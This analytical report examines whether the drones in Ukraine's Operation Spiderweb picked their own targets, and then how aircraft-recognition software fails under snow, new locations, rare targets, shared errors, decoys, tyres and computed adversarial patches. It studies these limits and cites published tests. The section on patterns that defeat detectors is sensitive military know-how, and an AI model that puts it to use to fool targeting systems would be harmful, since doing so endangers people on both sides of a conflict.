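The SSU itself made a more modest claim. In early June it wrote that the drones' control technology involved "combining autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention". It said that some drones lost their signal and switched to a planned route "using AI", and that their warheads went off automatically once they had approached and touched a specific target.

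Following a route is navigation, which ordinary autopilots have done for years. Janes, CSIS and Weaver all concluded from the released video that the drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists that flies an aircraft between points a person has set on a map. Chatham House credits ArduPilot with keeping drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal, which is what the SSU attributed to AI. The agency may have meant a more advanced capability, but its statement can be explained without one. Detonating a warhead on contact doesn't require recognising the target either.

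The statement omits how the drone got from the end of its planned route to the aircraft. The software may have stayed locked on to an aircraft that the pilot had already marked, the drone may have flown to a stored position where a particular bomber stood that morning, or an onboard detector may have searched the apron for a Tu-95 and chosen one. Only the last possibility would mean that a weapon had chosen a parked aircraft by itself, and the SSU has never claimed that this happened.

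In the translation that Janes quotes, the drones approached a "specifically designated target". This wording suggests that a person rather than the drones picked the target, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

President Zelensky said on the evening of the attack that each drone had its own pilot. This is hard to reconcile with drones that were supposed to pick their own targets, though the pilots could have been there only to launch and watch them. Maliuk gave more detail three weeks later, in the conversation with journalists that Stars and Stripes reported. He said the operators gathered at a command post and each received a target: "a specific plane was 'allocated.'" Each also had a model of the terrain and the route.

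Maliuk's account is the best evidence available on who chose the aircraft, but it has limits. He was talking to the press about an operation that had made his agency famous, so he had good reason to praise his pilots, and he declined to give details about communications. The plan made at five o'clock may also have been out of date by the time the drones arrived. If a bomber had moved, a person or a machine had to choose again. Weaver thinks that pilots took over at the end of the route and flew at whatever aircraft were available. In that version the targets are less fixed in advance than in Maliuk's, but a person still chooses them.

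Yurii Butusov, a Ukrainian journalist who follows the armed forces closely, reported something closer to autonomy. He wrote on 1 June that some drones had attacked "using auto-targeting", but he didn't define the term, which people commonly use for lock-on. The article that quoted both him and Clash Report also described a second, fixed-wing type of drone, whereas the SSU's later accounts mention only FPV drones. So at least some of what circulated that day was probably wrong.

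### What the video can and can't show

Weaver is a computer security researcher who develops small autonomous drones on the side, so he has no obvious motive to play down what such drones can do. He found nothing to support the claim that the drones were fully autonomous, and he argued from the video that pilots had flown them.

The drones in the long clips move at about 10 metres a second, although Weaver estimates that the airframe can reach 40. One of them lands on its target before exploding. Both the low speed and the landing would make sense if the pilot was far away and the video arrived late. With a delay of half a second, a drone flying at 40 metres a second travels 20 metres before the pilot sees where it was, compared with 5 metres at the lower speed. Weaver adds that software would have had no reason to space out the launches. Under software control, twenty drones could have taken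 off together and arrived before the guards could react.

The video does not rule out software, and Weaver doesn't claim that it does. A slow approach could also mean that a small computer needed time to process each picture, and a detector could have drawn boxes around the aircraft while a pilot flew.

A bigger gap in the video is that it would not show a drone finishing an attack alone after losing its signal, because pictures reach the pilot only while the link works. The released clips come from drones that were still in contact, so they provide good evidence about those drones but almost none about drones that had lost the link.

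CSIS infers from the precision of the hits that software probably helped. It notes that the SSU had marked weak points on pictures of the aircraft during planning, and that the drones in the video struck those places. It still concludes that the operation was "not fully autonomous" and that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), another Washington institute, is more cautious. It says that pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, and that machine vision may have guided the drones at the very end, but there is no direct evidence of that.

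The precision of the hits is weak evidence that software guided the drones, because skilled pilots who had studied the aircraft could have hit the same spots. The terminal guidance that Ukrainian makers have shown publicly might have done worse. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such system, which could finish an attack after losing its signal but could not aim at particular weak points on a vehicle. Unless the SSU had something better, a hit on an exact spot suggests that a person was flying the drone.

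### What has come out since

More than a year of interviews and investigations has so far added detail about pilots and radio links. If the drones had chosen their own targets, that work might have revealed it.

The SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* reports a television interview in which Maliuk praised the combination of human intelligence work and technology. He said the drones were unique because of their warheads and "several types of communication", and that the agency's best drone operators had gathered to carry out the plan. Kohanets's *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU’s Operation Spiderweb*, summarising a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says SSU engineers designed the drones with reinforced communications links. The agency would have had less need for strong links to pilots if it expected software to choose the targets, although it might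 have wanted both.

The fullest account from the technical side came on the first anniversary of the strike, in Stezhensky's interview with Valeriy Borovyk, *Cobweb architect details how Ukraine's drone strike began as a Moscow mission*. Borovyk, who founded the company that made the drones, First Contact, said his team had spent a year adapting its standard model for control over mobile phone networks. The team also trained SSU pilots. He didn't mention drones that recognise aircraft or choose between them.

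Borovyk said the SSU had told First Contact to prepare for an attack in Moscow, where pilots would have to steer through narrow windows and between buildings. He learned about the bomber bases from the news, and only then began to suspect that the drones were his. Maliuk has confirmed that the people who made the drones didn't know what they were for. If that is true, First Contact can't have knowingly built a bomber detector for this operation. Somebody else would have had to train one and install it after delivery.

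National Security Journal quotes Borovyk in January 2024 on his company's plans for "selecting the target with artificial intelligence", along with tracking it and covering the last stretch of the flight. The drones flown in 2025 may therefore have had an autonomous function, but the plans don't show that they did, and many other companies were working on the same technology at the time.

Borovyk's memory for numbers may also be unreliable. He said he believed 117 drones had hit their targets, which would mean every drone launched had succeeded.

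People probably chose the aircraft attacked in Operation Spiderweb, and an autopilot probably did much of the flying. Software may have completed some attacks after drones lost their signal. It is unknown whether the software ever picked an aircraft that no pilot or planner had chosen. The best reason to doubt it is that nobody who took part has said it did.

### Weapons that do choose

Some weapons select their own targets, or are said to, and a useful way to compare them is by what people decided before the weapon began selecting.

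Israel's Harpy is the oldest and clearest case. Its users decide which area it searches and what kinds of radar signal it responds to, but nobody chooses the individual radar. More than thirty years ago, militaries accepted a weapon that in that sense selects targets within a class. The Harpy's task is easier than picking out a bomber, though, because few other objects produce a military radar's signal.

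Ukrainian terminal guidance is a form of lock-on, so it leaves far less to the machine. In the system Euromaidan Press described, a pilot has to fly the drone to a point from which it can attack, and the attack may fail if the link is lost before then. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target recognition software lets drones lock on from up to two kilometres away. That is a long way for a small drone to fly unaided, and far enough to cross most of an airfield.

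The closest thing to an admission of a fully autonomous attack concerns soldiers, not aircraft. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test with ten quadcopters to *New Scientist* in June 2026. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) gives the details. The test took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew three to five kilometres to a set area and then attacked whatever they found. They had no communications link, so there is no video. Human-piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the company concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

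According to Kokhanovskyy, people had chosen only the area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. This is a simpler task than finding a Tu-95 beside an Il-76, because the software did not have to exclude any targets. He also said that the company never used the mode more widely. According to SOFX, Ukrainian rules forbid fully autonomous attacks in the final stage and require a person to verify the target. If the same rules applied in June 2025, an autonomous strike on a bomber would have broken them, so the SSU would have had a reason not to try one, and a reason not to admit it if it did.

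The claim that Russia's V2U drone finds its own targets comes from Ukraine, which sees the drone mainly from the outside. Ukrainian sources have also reported cameras and computers on newer versions of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed long-range drone that Russia now builds itself. The cameras could supply images to target-detection software, but they could just as well help a remote pilot steer or help the drone navigate by landmarks.

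| Weapon | What people settled beforehand | What they left to software |
|---|---|---|
| Spiderweb drones, as the SSU describes them | The individual aircraft | The route after a lost signal, and perhaps the final approach |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | The individual target | The final approach |
| Harpy | The area and the kinds of radar | Which radar to attack, and when |
| V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it | Unclear | Finding and choosing a target |
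| Aero Center's test drones | The area | Everything else |

### Attacks on parked aircraft in 2026

The most serious attacks on parked aircraft since Spiderweb came in the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran from 28 February 2026. On 27 March, Iranian drones and missiles struck Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. *Iran’s Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* (Bremer and Grieco, 2026) reports that the strike destroyed an E-3 Sentry, the American counterpart of the A-50, and damaged several KC-135 refuelling tankers. An attack earlier that month had damaged five KC-135s at the same base. Before this war, no enemy had ever destroyed an E-3 or damaged a KC-135.

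The National (2026) describes a strike with up to 30 Shahed drones and six ballistic missiles that hit the E-3 precisely on its rotating radar. It dates the strike to early March and mentions five tankers, so it may have merged the two attacks. An analyst it quotes saw a "dramatic improvement" in Iranian weapons, which had often missed by a wide margin but were now landing within metres of the intended point.

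Good satellite navigation, as well as machine vision, could explain a hit like that, because it is accurate to within metres when the user has an up-to-date position for the target. An E-3 is more than 40 metres long, so a drone that comes down within five metres of its middle will hit it if the aircraft hasn't moved. With dozens of weapons in the air, one of them could have struck the radar by design or by luck.

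Christoph Bergs of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, saw "a deliberate targeting pattern" in the Iranian attacks on radars, communications equipment, base infrastructure and aircraft, according to RUSI's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026). This pattern is evidence that Iran's planners had priorities, but it does not show whether the weapons could tell an E-3 from a tanker.

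RUSI's *Clear Warning* calls this the first major war between states in which both sides used loitering munitions. The term properly means a weapon that waits over an area until a target appears, but people also apply it to Shaheds that fly straight to coordinates entered before launch, so the label alone doesn't show whether a weapon chose its own target.

To show that a weapon recognized its target, a strike would have to be one that stored coordinates can't explain, such as a weapon with no pilot in contact finding an aircraft that had moved to a new stand after planners last saw it. No public account of the Iranian attacks seems to include such a case. A somewhat closer example comes from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who said, according to Litnarovych, that a Ukrainian drone had destroyed a Tu-22M3 just after it landed. Stored coordinates explain that strike less well,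 but a pilot with a live picture or a planner who knew when the bomber was due back would fully explain it.

Ukraine has also continued to attack bombers at long range. On 17 July 2026 an SSU drone tore the tail off a Tu-95. The SSU announced that in a later attack it hit another Tu-95 at Engels, a bomber base in Russia's Saratov region, with drones that had flown about 800 kilometres. Recognition software would be most useful in attacks at this range, but how the drones found the bomber does not seem to be public. According to the SSU's preliminary account, they also struck an ammunition depot and a fuel depot, which a drone can do with only map coordinates. Coordinates are also enough to hit a bomber if it hasn't moved since the last satellite picture.

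## How often does recognition fail outside its test conditions?

No military seems to have published an error rate for software that recognises parked aircraft in war. The public evidence comes from a few American military tests on other targets and a larger number of academic tests in which researchers change the weather, light or location for a working detector. Detectors usually do worse after such a change, losing anywhere from a few per cent of their performance to all of it, depending on what changed.

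### What changes on an airfield

A detector's high test score may not carry over to real use, according to *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026). One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the images used to train a model and those it processes in use. For example, a detector trained on satellite images of Tu-95 bombers on dry concrete in summer could score well on more images from the same collection but do worse on images taken in other conditions.

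In January, snow on the wings and apron makes the edge between a pale bomber and the ground faint or invisible. Olenya, one of the bases hit in Operation Spiderweb, is in the Arctic and has snow on the ground for roughly half the year. Because the winter sun is low, one aircraft's tail can cast a shadow across the next one's wing. A fuel truck or maintenance platform may hide an engine, or the air force may have repainted a bomber for an anniversary. A drone coming in low views the aircraft at a slant, an angle missing from the satellite pictures. Smoke from the first hit also drifts across the aircraft that later drones are looking for.

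In all these cases a Tu-95 looks different from the Tu-95s in the training pictures. The mix of aircraft can also change while each type looks the same as before, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a label shift. A label shift made the C-130 scores misleading at the airfield full of An-12s.

### The Air Force algorithm that was confidently wrong

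In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. At first, the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles using a second sensor, which viewed them from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time on the second sensor's data, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

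The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its accuracy before it fell to 25%. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," Simpson said. He said it had performed well under the original conditions but gave no figure, so how far its accuracy fell is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test doesn't show how much of the failure the angle caused.

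In Simpson's test, the confidence stayed high while most of the answers were wrong. For a weapon, this is more worrying than the low accuracy, because a confidence threshold meant to stop attacks in unfamiliar conditions would probably have let many of the wrong answers through. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the research, warns that even subtle shifts can cause such confident errors.

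Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, blames this brittleness on training data with too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others. Armies have more trouble collecting additional images than makers of driverless cars do, because Russian missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Pictures of aircraft are easier to find, but few show a snow-covered bomber from the height of a low-flying drone.

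### Maven and the snow

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for finding military objects in drone video, satellite pictures and other data. According to a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by Nordot, a news platform, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 60% and 84% and adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. The emphasis on deserts is a plausible reason for the lower accuracy in snow.

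Neither summary defines a correct identification. If the 60% is recall, it doesn't measure how often Maven reported a tank where there was none. The summaries also give no figure for soldiers in snow. People see less in snow too, so the 24-point gap may have widened or stayed about the same.

These figures are years old. The Pentagon has had time since then to add snowy pictures to the training data, but no newer accuracy figure seems to be public. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, says that every US combatant command now uses the software.

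Reports of two recent military trials give no error rates. The US Army has tried its own target recognition software with an operational unit and plans a flight test in Arizona. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army trains the software on pictures from a range of environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions, which is a sensible answer to the problem Cummings describes. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) reports a test on an F-35 fighter and describes the shortage of good training data as a weakness of military AI.

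### What academic tests have found since 2025

*AegisBench* (2026) tested three detectors that find people in pictures from search-and-rescue drones. None lost more than 11% of its recall in simulated rain, but all three lost all of it in low light. A test in rain alone would have made the detectors look robust, and an average of the two results would not have reflected their performance in either condition.

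Snow is often among the harder conditions. *WiSE-OD* (2025) adds artificial snow, blur and other damage to infrared pictures. Across eleven settings of one method, AP50 reached about 47 with defocus blur but never rose much above 11 with snow. An infrared camera therefore doesn't guarantee reliable recognition in snow, although artificial snow may differ from real snow. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) added falling snow to pictures of people, which cut one network's accuracy from 73.1% to 58.2% but a stronger network's only from 94.3% to 89.7%. A better network can therefore sometimes avoid much of the loss.

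Detectors also become less accurate when they are used in a new place. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) studied vehicle detectors moved to a region with different roads, vehicles, light and camera angles. They used an image generator to help adapt the detectors to the new region, which raised AP50 by 4 to 23% over training on the old region alone. To do this for an enemy airfield, an air force needs some recent pictures of it, preferably from the camera the weapon will carry.

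When a detector fails in a new place, researchers often can't tell which change caused the failure. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) identifies this problem in existing test collections, where location, season and other factors vary together. One solution is to simulate the conditions. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025) built six sets of simulated aerial images, each with its own weather, and trained one detector on each. They then tested the detectors on mixtures of weather that differed from the training data. However, simulated snow may lack whatever makes real snow difficult for detectors.

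The best evidence that recognition can work well outside its test conditions comes from the LEVIRDet project. Yang and colleagues trained their detector once, on pictures from many satellites and aircraft, and ran it on nine outside test collections without further training. Its average score was 80.56. The strongest rival method scored 75.54, even though its developers had trained it on each of those collections. Three of the nine collections shared image sources with LEVIRDet's training data. Broad training can evidently prevent much of the drop in performance caused by a new camera or place. It is less clear whether it does the same for bad weather, because just over half of the training pictures come from Google and Baidu maps, which generally use clear daytime images.

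Detectors that search for objects matching a written description have not proved as resilient. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), the best of them scored 0.53 on the easiest aerial dataset, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The score fell sharply on FAIR1M, which has more specific classes.

### Could the weapon notice and hold its fire?

A drone that could detect unfamiliar conditions could call off its attack. One approach is to estimate a detector's accuracy from its own outputs, without a person checking them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses a family of such methods for radar and finds that they tend to overestimate accuracy under distribution shift, which makes the estimates least reliable in the unfamiliar conditions they would need to detect.

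The paper's alternative measures how far the detector's outputs have moved from the mix of labels in its training data. This should catch a detector that suddenly classifies everything as background. But the mix on an airfield also changes whenever aircraft arrive or leave, so the method seems likely to have trouble distinguishing a failing detector from ordinary changes in traffic.

Checking picture quality is also not a reliable way to tell whether a detector will work. According to *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), shifts that look alike to a person can affect detectors differently. A detector might perform as well as usual on a hazy picture but fail on a sharp picture of a snow-covered wing. The paper therefore tries to predict, from a single image, how the detector would perform at each possible threshold under the current conditions.

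Even a good warning would sometimes stop the drone from attacking a real bomber, and a force that has flown its drones hundreds of kilometres will be tempted to switch the warning off.

### Why most reports can be wrong when the target is rare

Many of a detector's reports can be wrong even when the aircraft look the same as they did in testing. Suppose 10 of the 100 aircraft at a base are Tu-95s. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly reports 5% of the other aircraft as Tu-95s. On average, it reports 9.5 of the 10 Tu-95s and 4.5 of the 90 other aircraft, so about 32% of its reports are wrong.

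Now suppose that eight of the bombers have left and eight transports have taken their places. The detector reports 1.9 of the two bombers and 4.9 of the 98 other aircraft, so 72% of its reports are wrong. For *N* aircraft, of which *n* are of the type sought, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

share of reports that are wrong = *f*(*N* − *n*) / [*rn* + *f*(*N* − *n*)]

The table also includes a stricter threshold. Its 80% recall and 1% false-alarm rate are invented for illustration, because the tradeoff between recall and false alarms varies by detector.

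| Tu-95s among 100 aircraft | Threshold | Real Tu-95s reported | False alarms | Share of reports wrong | Tu-95s missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% | 0.5 |
| 10 | Strict | 8.0 | 0.9 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 1.9 | 4.9 | 72% | 0.1 |
| 2 | Strict | 1.6 | 1.0 | 38% | 0.4 |
| 0 | Ordinary | 0 | 5.0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | Strict | 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

With ten bombers present, the strict threshold removes four-fifths of the false alarms but misses an average of 1.5 more bombers. With only two present, more than a third of the reports at that threshold are still wrong. If all the bombers have left, every report is wrong at any threshold, and a commander working from yesterday's satellite picture may not know they have left.

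With two bombers present and 80% recall, the wrong share would fall below 10% only if the false-alarm rate were under about 0.18%, or one aircraft in 550. Even if engineers saw no false alarms in testing, they would need about 1,650 independent pictures of other aircraft to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. They would also need a separate set for each condition that might change the rate, such as snow or dusk.

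A drone that dives at the first aircraft it reports faces roughly the risks in the table. One that inspects the whole apron and then picks the highest-scoring aircraft should do better, provided real Tu-95s usually score higher than their look-alikes. But inspecting the whole apron takes more time over a defended base, and it doesn't help if the bombers have left.

Some aircraft are also easier to confuse with a Tu-95 than others, but the calculation treats them all alike. An average false-alarm rate of 5% could come from nine look-alikes that the detector mistakes for a Tu-95 half the time and 81 other aircraft that it never does. That detector would raise almost no false alarms at a base full of fighters, but about 20 at a base with 40 of the look-alikes.

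Developers can sometimes reduce false alarms easily if they know which look-alike causes them. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), many of an excavator detector's false alarms were ground graders, another kind of construction vehicle. When the researchers retrained it with graders as a separate class, its precision rose from 81% to 91%. Someone has to notice the look-alike first, though, and a weapon's developers may never see what it mistook for a Tu-95.

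### Ten weapons with the same weakness

If a future attack on the scale of Operation Spiderweb used search-and-attack drones, most or all of them would probably carry the same detector, so they would likely make the same recognition errors.

If ten weapons each have a 5% chance of attacking the wrong type and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one error. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the weapons share every error, there is a 95% chance that all ten are right and a 5% chance that all ten attack the wrong type.

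Real weapons would fall somewhere in between. Suppose each weapon errs 1% of the time in ordinary conditions and 81% of the time in conditions its developers never trained it for, which occur one day in twenty. The average error rate is still 5%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Errors shared on bad days | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one weapon errs | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| More than half err | About 3 in a million | 4.9% | 5% |
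| All ten err | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.6% | 5% |
| Average number of errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is the same in every column, so a single weapon's error rate is not enough to tell which column describes a force. Partly shared errors are also easy to overlook. A force whose weapons fully share their errors would more likely than not complete its first 13 attacks without an error. A hundred successful flights over a dry apron would be little evidence of how well the weapons recognize aircraft in snow.

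Copies of a network give the same answer to the same picture, but drones running them can make different errors because they never see exactly the same picture. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's early algorithms processed each frame of a video separately, and that the marks on the screen flickered because the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Errors of that kind tend to cancel out if the software combines many frames or several drones compare results. Errors caused by snow on every wing, or by an aircraft type missing from the training data, affect all the frames and all the drones. Requiring two drones to agree before either attacks would cut a 5% error rate to 0.25% if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 5% if they shared every error.

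Different models can fail in the same conditions, so using several helps less than one might hope. All three detectors in *AegisBench* failed in low light. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares four detectors, three from one family and one of a different design. As image quality drops, their scores fall in much the same way. Detectors with similar average scores could still make different mistakes, with one missing objects that another finds. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) comes closer to showing that detectors make the same mistake. In a drone picture taken in snow and fog, every method it compared missed the buses, because snow on them made them look unlike the buses in the training data. That is only one scene, but snow on a bomber's wings would create the same problem.

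Adding a different kind of sensor would probably make the errors more independent than adding a second model that uses the same video. People can share errors too, since a wrong briefing can mislead every pilot who hears it.

### When the type is right and the target is wrong

Besides mislabeling an aircraft, such as calling a transport a "Tu-95", a detector can label one correctly and guide the weapon to a target that its commander would never have chosen. The A-50 at Ivanovo had no engines, but "A-50" was still the correct label. An Il-76 may belong to a cargo airline. A C-130 has the same shape whether it is carrying troops and ammunition or delivering supplies to civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) describes C-130s dropping pallets of supplies to more than 55 remote Pacific islands on a festive mission.

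A detector could score 100% on precision and recall and still send a weapon to a retired bomber, a neutral country's transport or an aircraft with a rescue crew beside it, because neither measure counts these as errors. More training pictures of the aircraft type would not help, because they can't show who owns a particular aircraft, what it is doing or who is nearby. Markings or people visible in the weapon's own image may provide some of that information if the weapon has software to detect them, but the rest has to come from other sources.

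People also misjudge targets. In August 2021, Americans controlling a drone over Kabul watched a car, wrongly concluded that it carried a bomb, and killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. A member of the Maven team argued that the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone video sooner. Software that pointed out people near the car might have helped, but software that only recognised cars would not have, because the operators already knew it was a car.

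Some strikes go wrong with no recognition error of either kind. Manson told Hendrix about a case in Afghanistan in 2001. A targeting device ran out of battery and restarted with its own position in place of the enemy's, so the missile hit the American operators.

### Are people any better?

Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, and in Bloomberg's later figures Maven trailed the soldiers by 24 points. This record contradicts a Maven team member, quoted by Kraus, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 and claimed, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Weisgerber reports in *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own — Yet* that General Mike Holmes of the US Air Force also said in 2019 that the algorithms were not yet as reliable as teams of people.

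His claim is more plausible for particular tasks. In Somalia, Maven also detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. In *Overhead MNIST* (2021), a network classified small satellite images with 96.4% accuracy, against 93.86% for a human labeller, who had the most trouble with parking lots and helicopters. The labeller had no previous experience of the task, so the result is a poor guide to how a trained analyst would do.

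Whether a model outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how researchers announced in 2015 that a model had beaten people at labelling ImageNet photographs, where the reported human error rate was 5.1%. A more careful study later found that only models from 2020 matched the best human labeller. Much of the human error was in labelling dog breeds, and without them the best labeller's error rate fell below 1.3%. Aircraft types are also hard to tell apart without training. A pilot who has studied the An-12 and C-130 for months should confuse them far less often than a passer-by would.

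The Maven comparison is the most relevant of these because it involved soldiers and military targets, but the targets were tanks. No one seems to have published a fair test for parked aircraft. Such a test would give trained pilots and a detector the same drone video, in sun and in snow, and the same few seconds to answer. It would count false alarms as well as misses, and let both the pilots and the detector answer "I can't tell".

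## How do decoys, paint and covered wings mislead recognition?

Even a fair test of pilots against a detector would measure only mistakes that nobody was trying to cause, such as those due to snow on a bomber. The bomber's owner can search for whatever confuses the detector most and put that on every wing. A detector that fails on one in a thousand of the ways a Tu-95 can look would score 99.9% in a test that sampled them evenly, but it would score zero if an opponent found one of those appearances and applied it to the whole fleet.

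An opponent can also switch to a new disguise once developers have trained the detector to handle the old one. Snow, by contrast, looks much the same from one winter to the next.

Russia has painted pictures of aircraft on its aprons and laid tyres on real aircraft. Researchers have also used computers to design patterns that make a detector miss an aircraft, but they have tested these mostly on screens and scale models.

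### False aircraft

On 2 April 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published a satellite picture of a Su-30 fighter painted on the concrete at Kirovskoe, an airfield in occupied Crimea. According to The Defense Post, the ministry had seen similar paintings at at least 12 other Russian air bases and thought Russia meant them to "obfuscate Ukrainian targeting efforts". The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) dates the paintings at three of these bases, Belbek, Gvardeyskoye and Krymsk, to the summer or autumn of 2023. A satellite picture in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* shows silhouettes of Tu-95s on the apron at Engels, next to a real Tu-95.

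A flat painting has the right outline from straight above, which is the view in most public training pictures. It looks less convincing from a low-flying drone, because it has no height and hides nothing behind it. It also never moves. The British ministry noticed that Russian helicopters regularly landed on the painted fighters, "completely undermining the deception attempt". Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes* reports that the ministry also said the landings revealed how many aircraft the bases really had. A detector that scores each object separately might report both a helicopter and a fighter, though an analyst would see at once that one can't be parked on top of the other.

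According to The Aviationist, the paintings have probably helped prevent some Ukrainian attacks. This is possible, but outsiders have no way to count attacks that didn't happen.

Inflatable aircraft have height and cast a shadow, and manufacturers can add heaters or radar reflectors. In August 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said a simple inflatable F-35 would not be convincing because advanced algorithms would lead an enemy to discount it immediately. He said a decoy has to imitate the aircraft's signature, meaning what various sensors pick up from it, and its "pattern of life". A real fighter flies, refuels and has people around it. The War Zone reports that both sides in Ukraine have used physical decoys, Ukraine more than Russia, but the false aircraft in the dated satellite pictures of Russian bases are painted on the ground.

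A retired aircraft may be the best decoy, since it has the right shape, size and materials. At Ivanovo, an A-50 without engines drew at least one Ukrainian drone, whether or not Russia had left it there as a decoy.

### Tyres on the wings

Nobody disputes that Russia put tyres on several types of aircraft for more than a year. A satellite picture from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 at Engels with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. The War Zone counted at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s with tyres at the base. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya.

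The reason for the tyres is less certain. Business Insider reported that some observers thought they were shields against explosions. The War Zone argued that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored pictures. Its main evidence was that the tyres appeared just after Ukraine announced that it had adapted its Neptune missile, which reportedly homes on infrared images, to hit targets on land.

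In a public discussion of AI in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when a plane pictured from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as confirmation that Russia used tyres to confuse such models, while The Defense Post (2024) wrote only that this was "likely" the aim.

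Moore's remark is good evidence that American specialists know of models that tyres confuse. It is weak evidence of what Russia intended, and no evidence that a Ukrainian weapon ever missed a bomber because of tyres. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and used them to make a point about software. She didn't name a weapon or say how far any model's accuracy fell, and her command is responsible for the Middle East, not Russia.

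Operation Spiderweb destroyed four Tu-95s at Olenya seven months after the DroneXL report, but that does not settle whether tyres mislead automatic recognition either. People probably chose those aircraft, and a pilot can still recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

Tyres barely change an aircraft's outline, so a detector that they confuse must have learned to rely partly on what the top of a wing usually looks like. Developers can correct this by training the detector on pictures of wings with tyres. Moore's main concern was how long that takes. She said that if the fix takes six months, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. So she wanted the people who use a model to be able to label new pictures and retrain it themselves.

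*Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) reports that Russia had begun painting vivid stripes on military vehicles to protect them from AI-assisted drones. Todd Humphreys, who runs the laboratory at the University of Texas, agreed that the stripes could work because the vehicles no longer looked like the training pictures, but he gave any one paint scheme a "brief shelf life". Retraining would take thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. A ground crew can lay tyres on an aircraft's wings in an afternoon, so the disguise has the advantage until someone has collected or generated enough pictures of it.

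### Patterns that a computer designs

An adversarial patch is a pattern that a computer has adjusted to lower a particular detector's scores. A patch that looks to a person like a coloured square may lower the whole aircraft's score so much that the detector doesn't report the aircraft.

Researchers from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities published an early test on aircraft. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, pasted patches into about 850 overhead pictures of aircraft and ran a detector on them. Any object that covers part of an aircraft makes it harder to recognise, so they repeated the test with patches of random coloured dots. The table gives average precision, on a scale where the same detector scores 100 without patches:

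| Patch | Random dots | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

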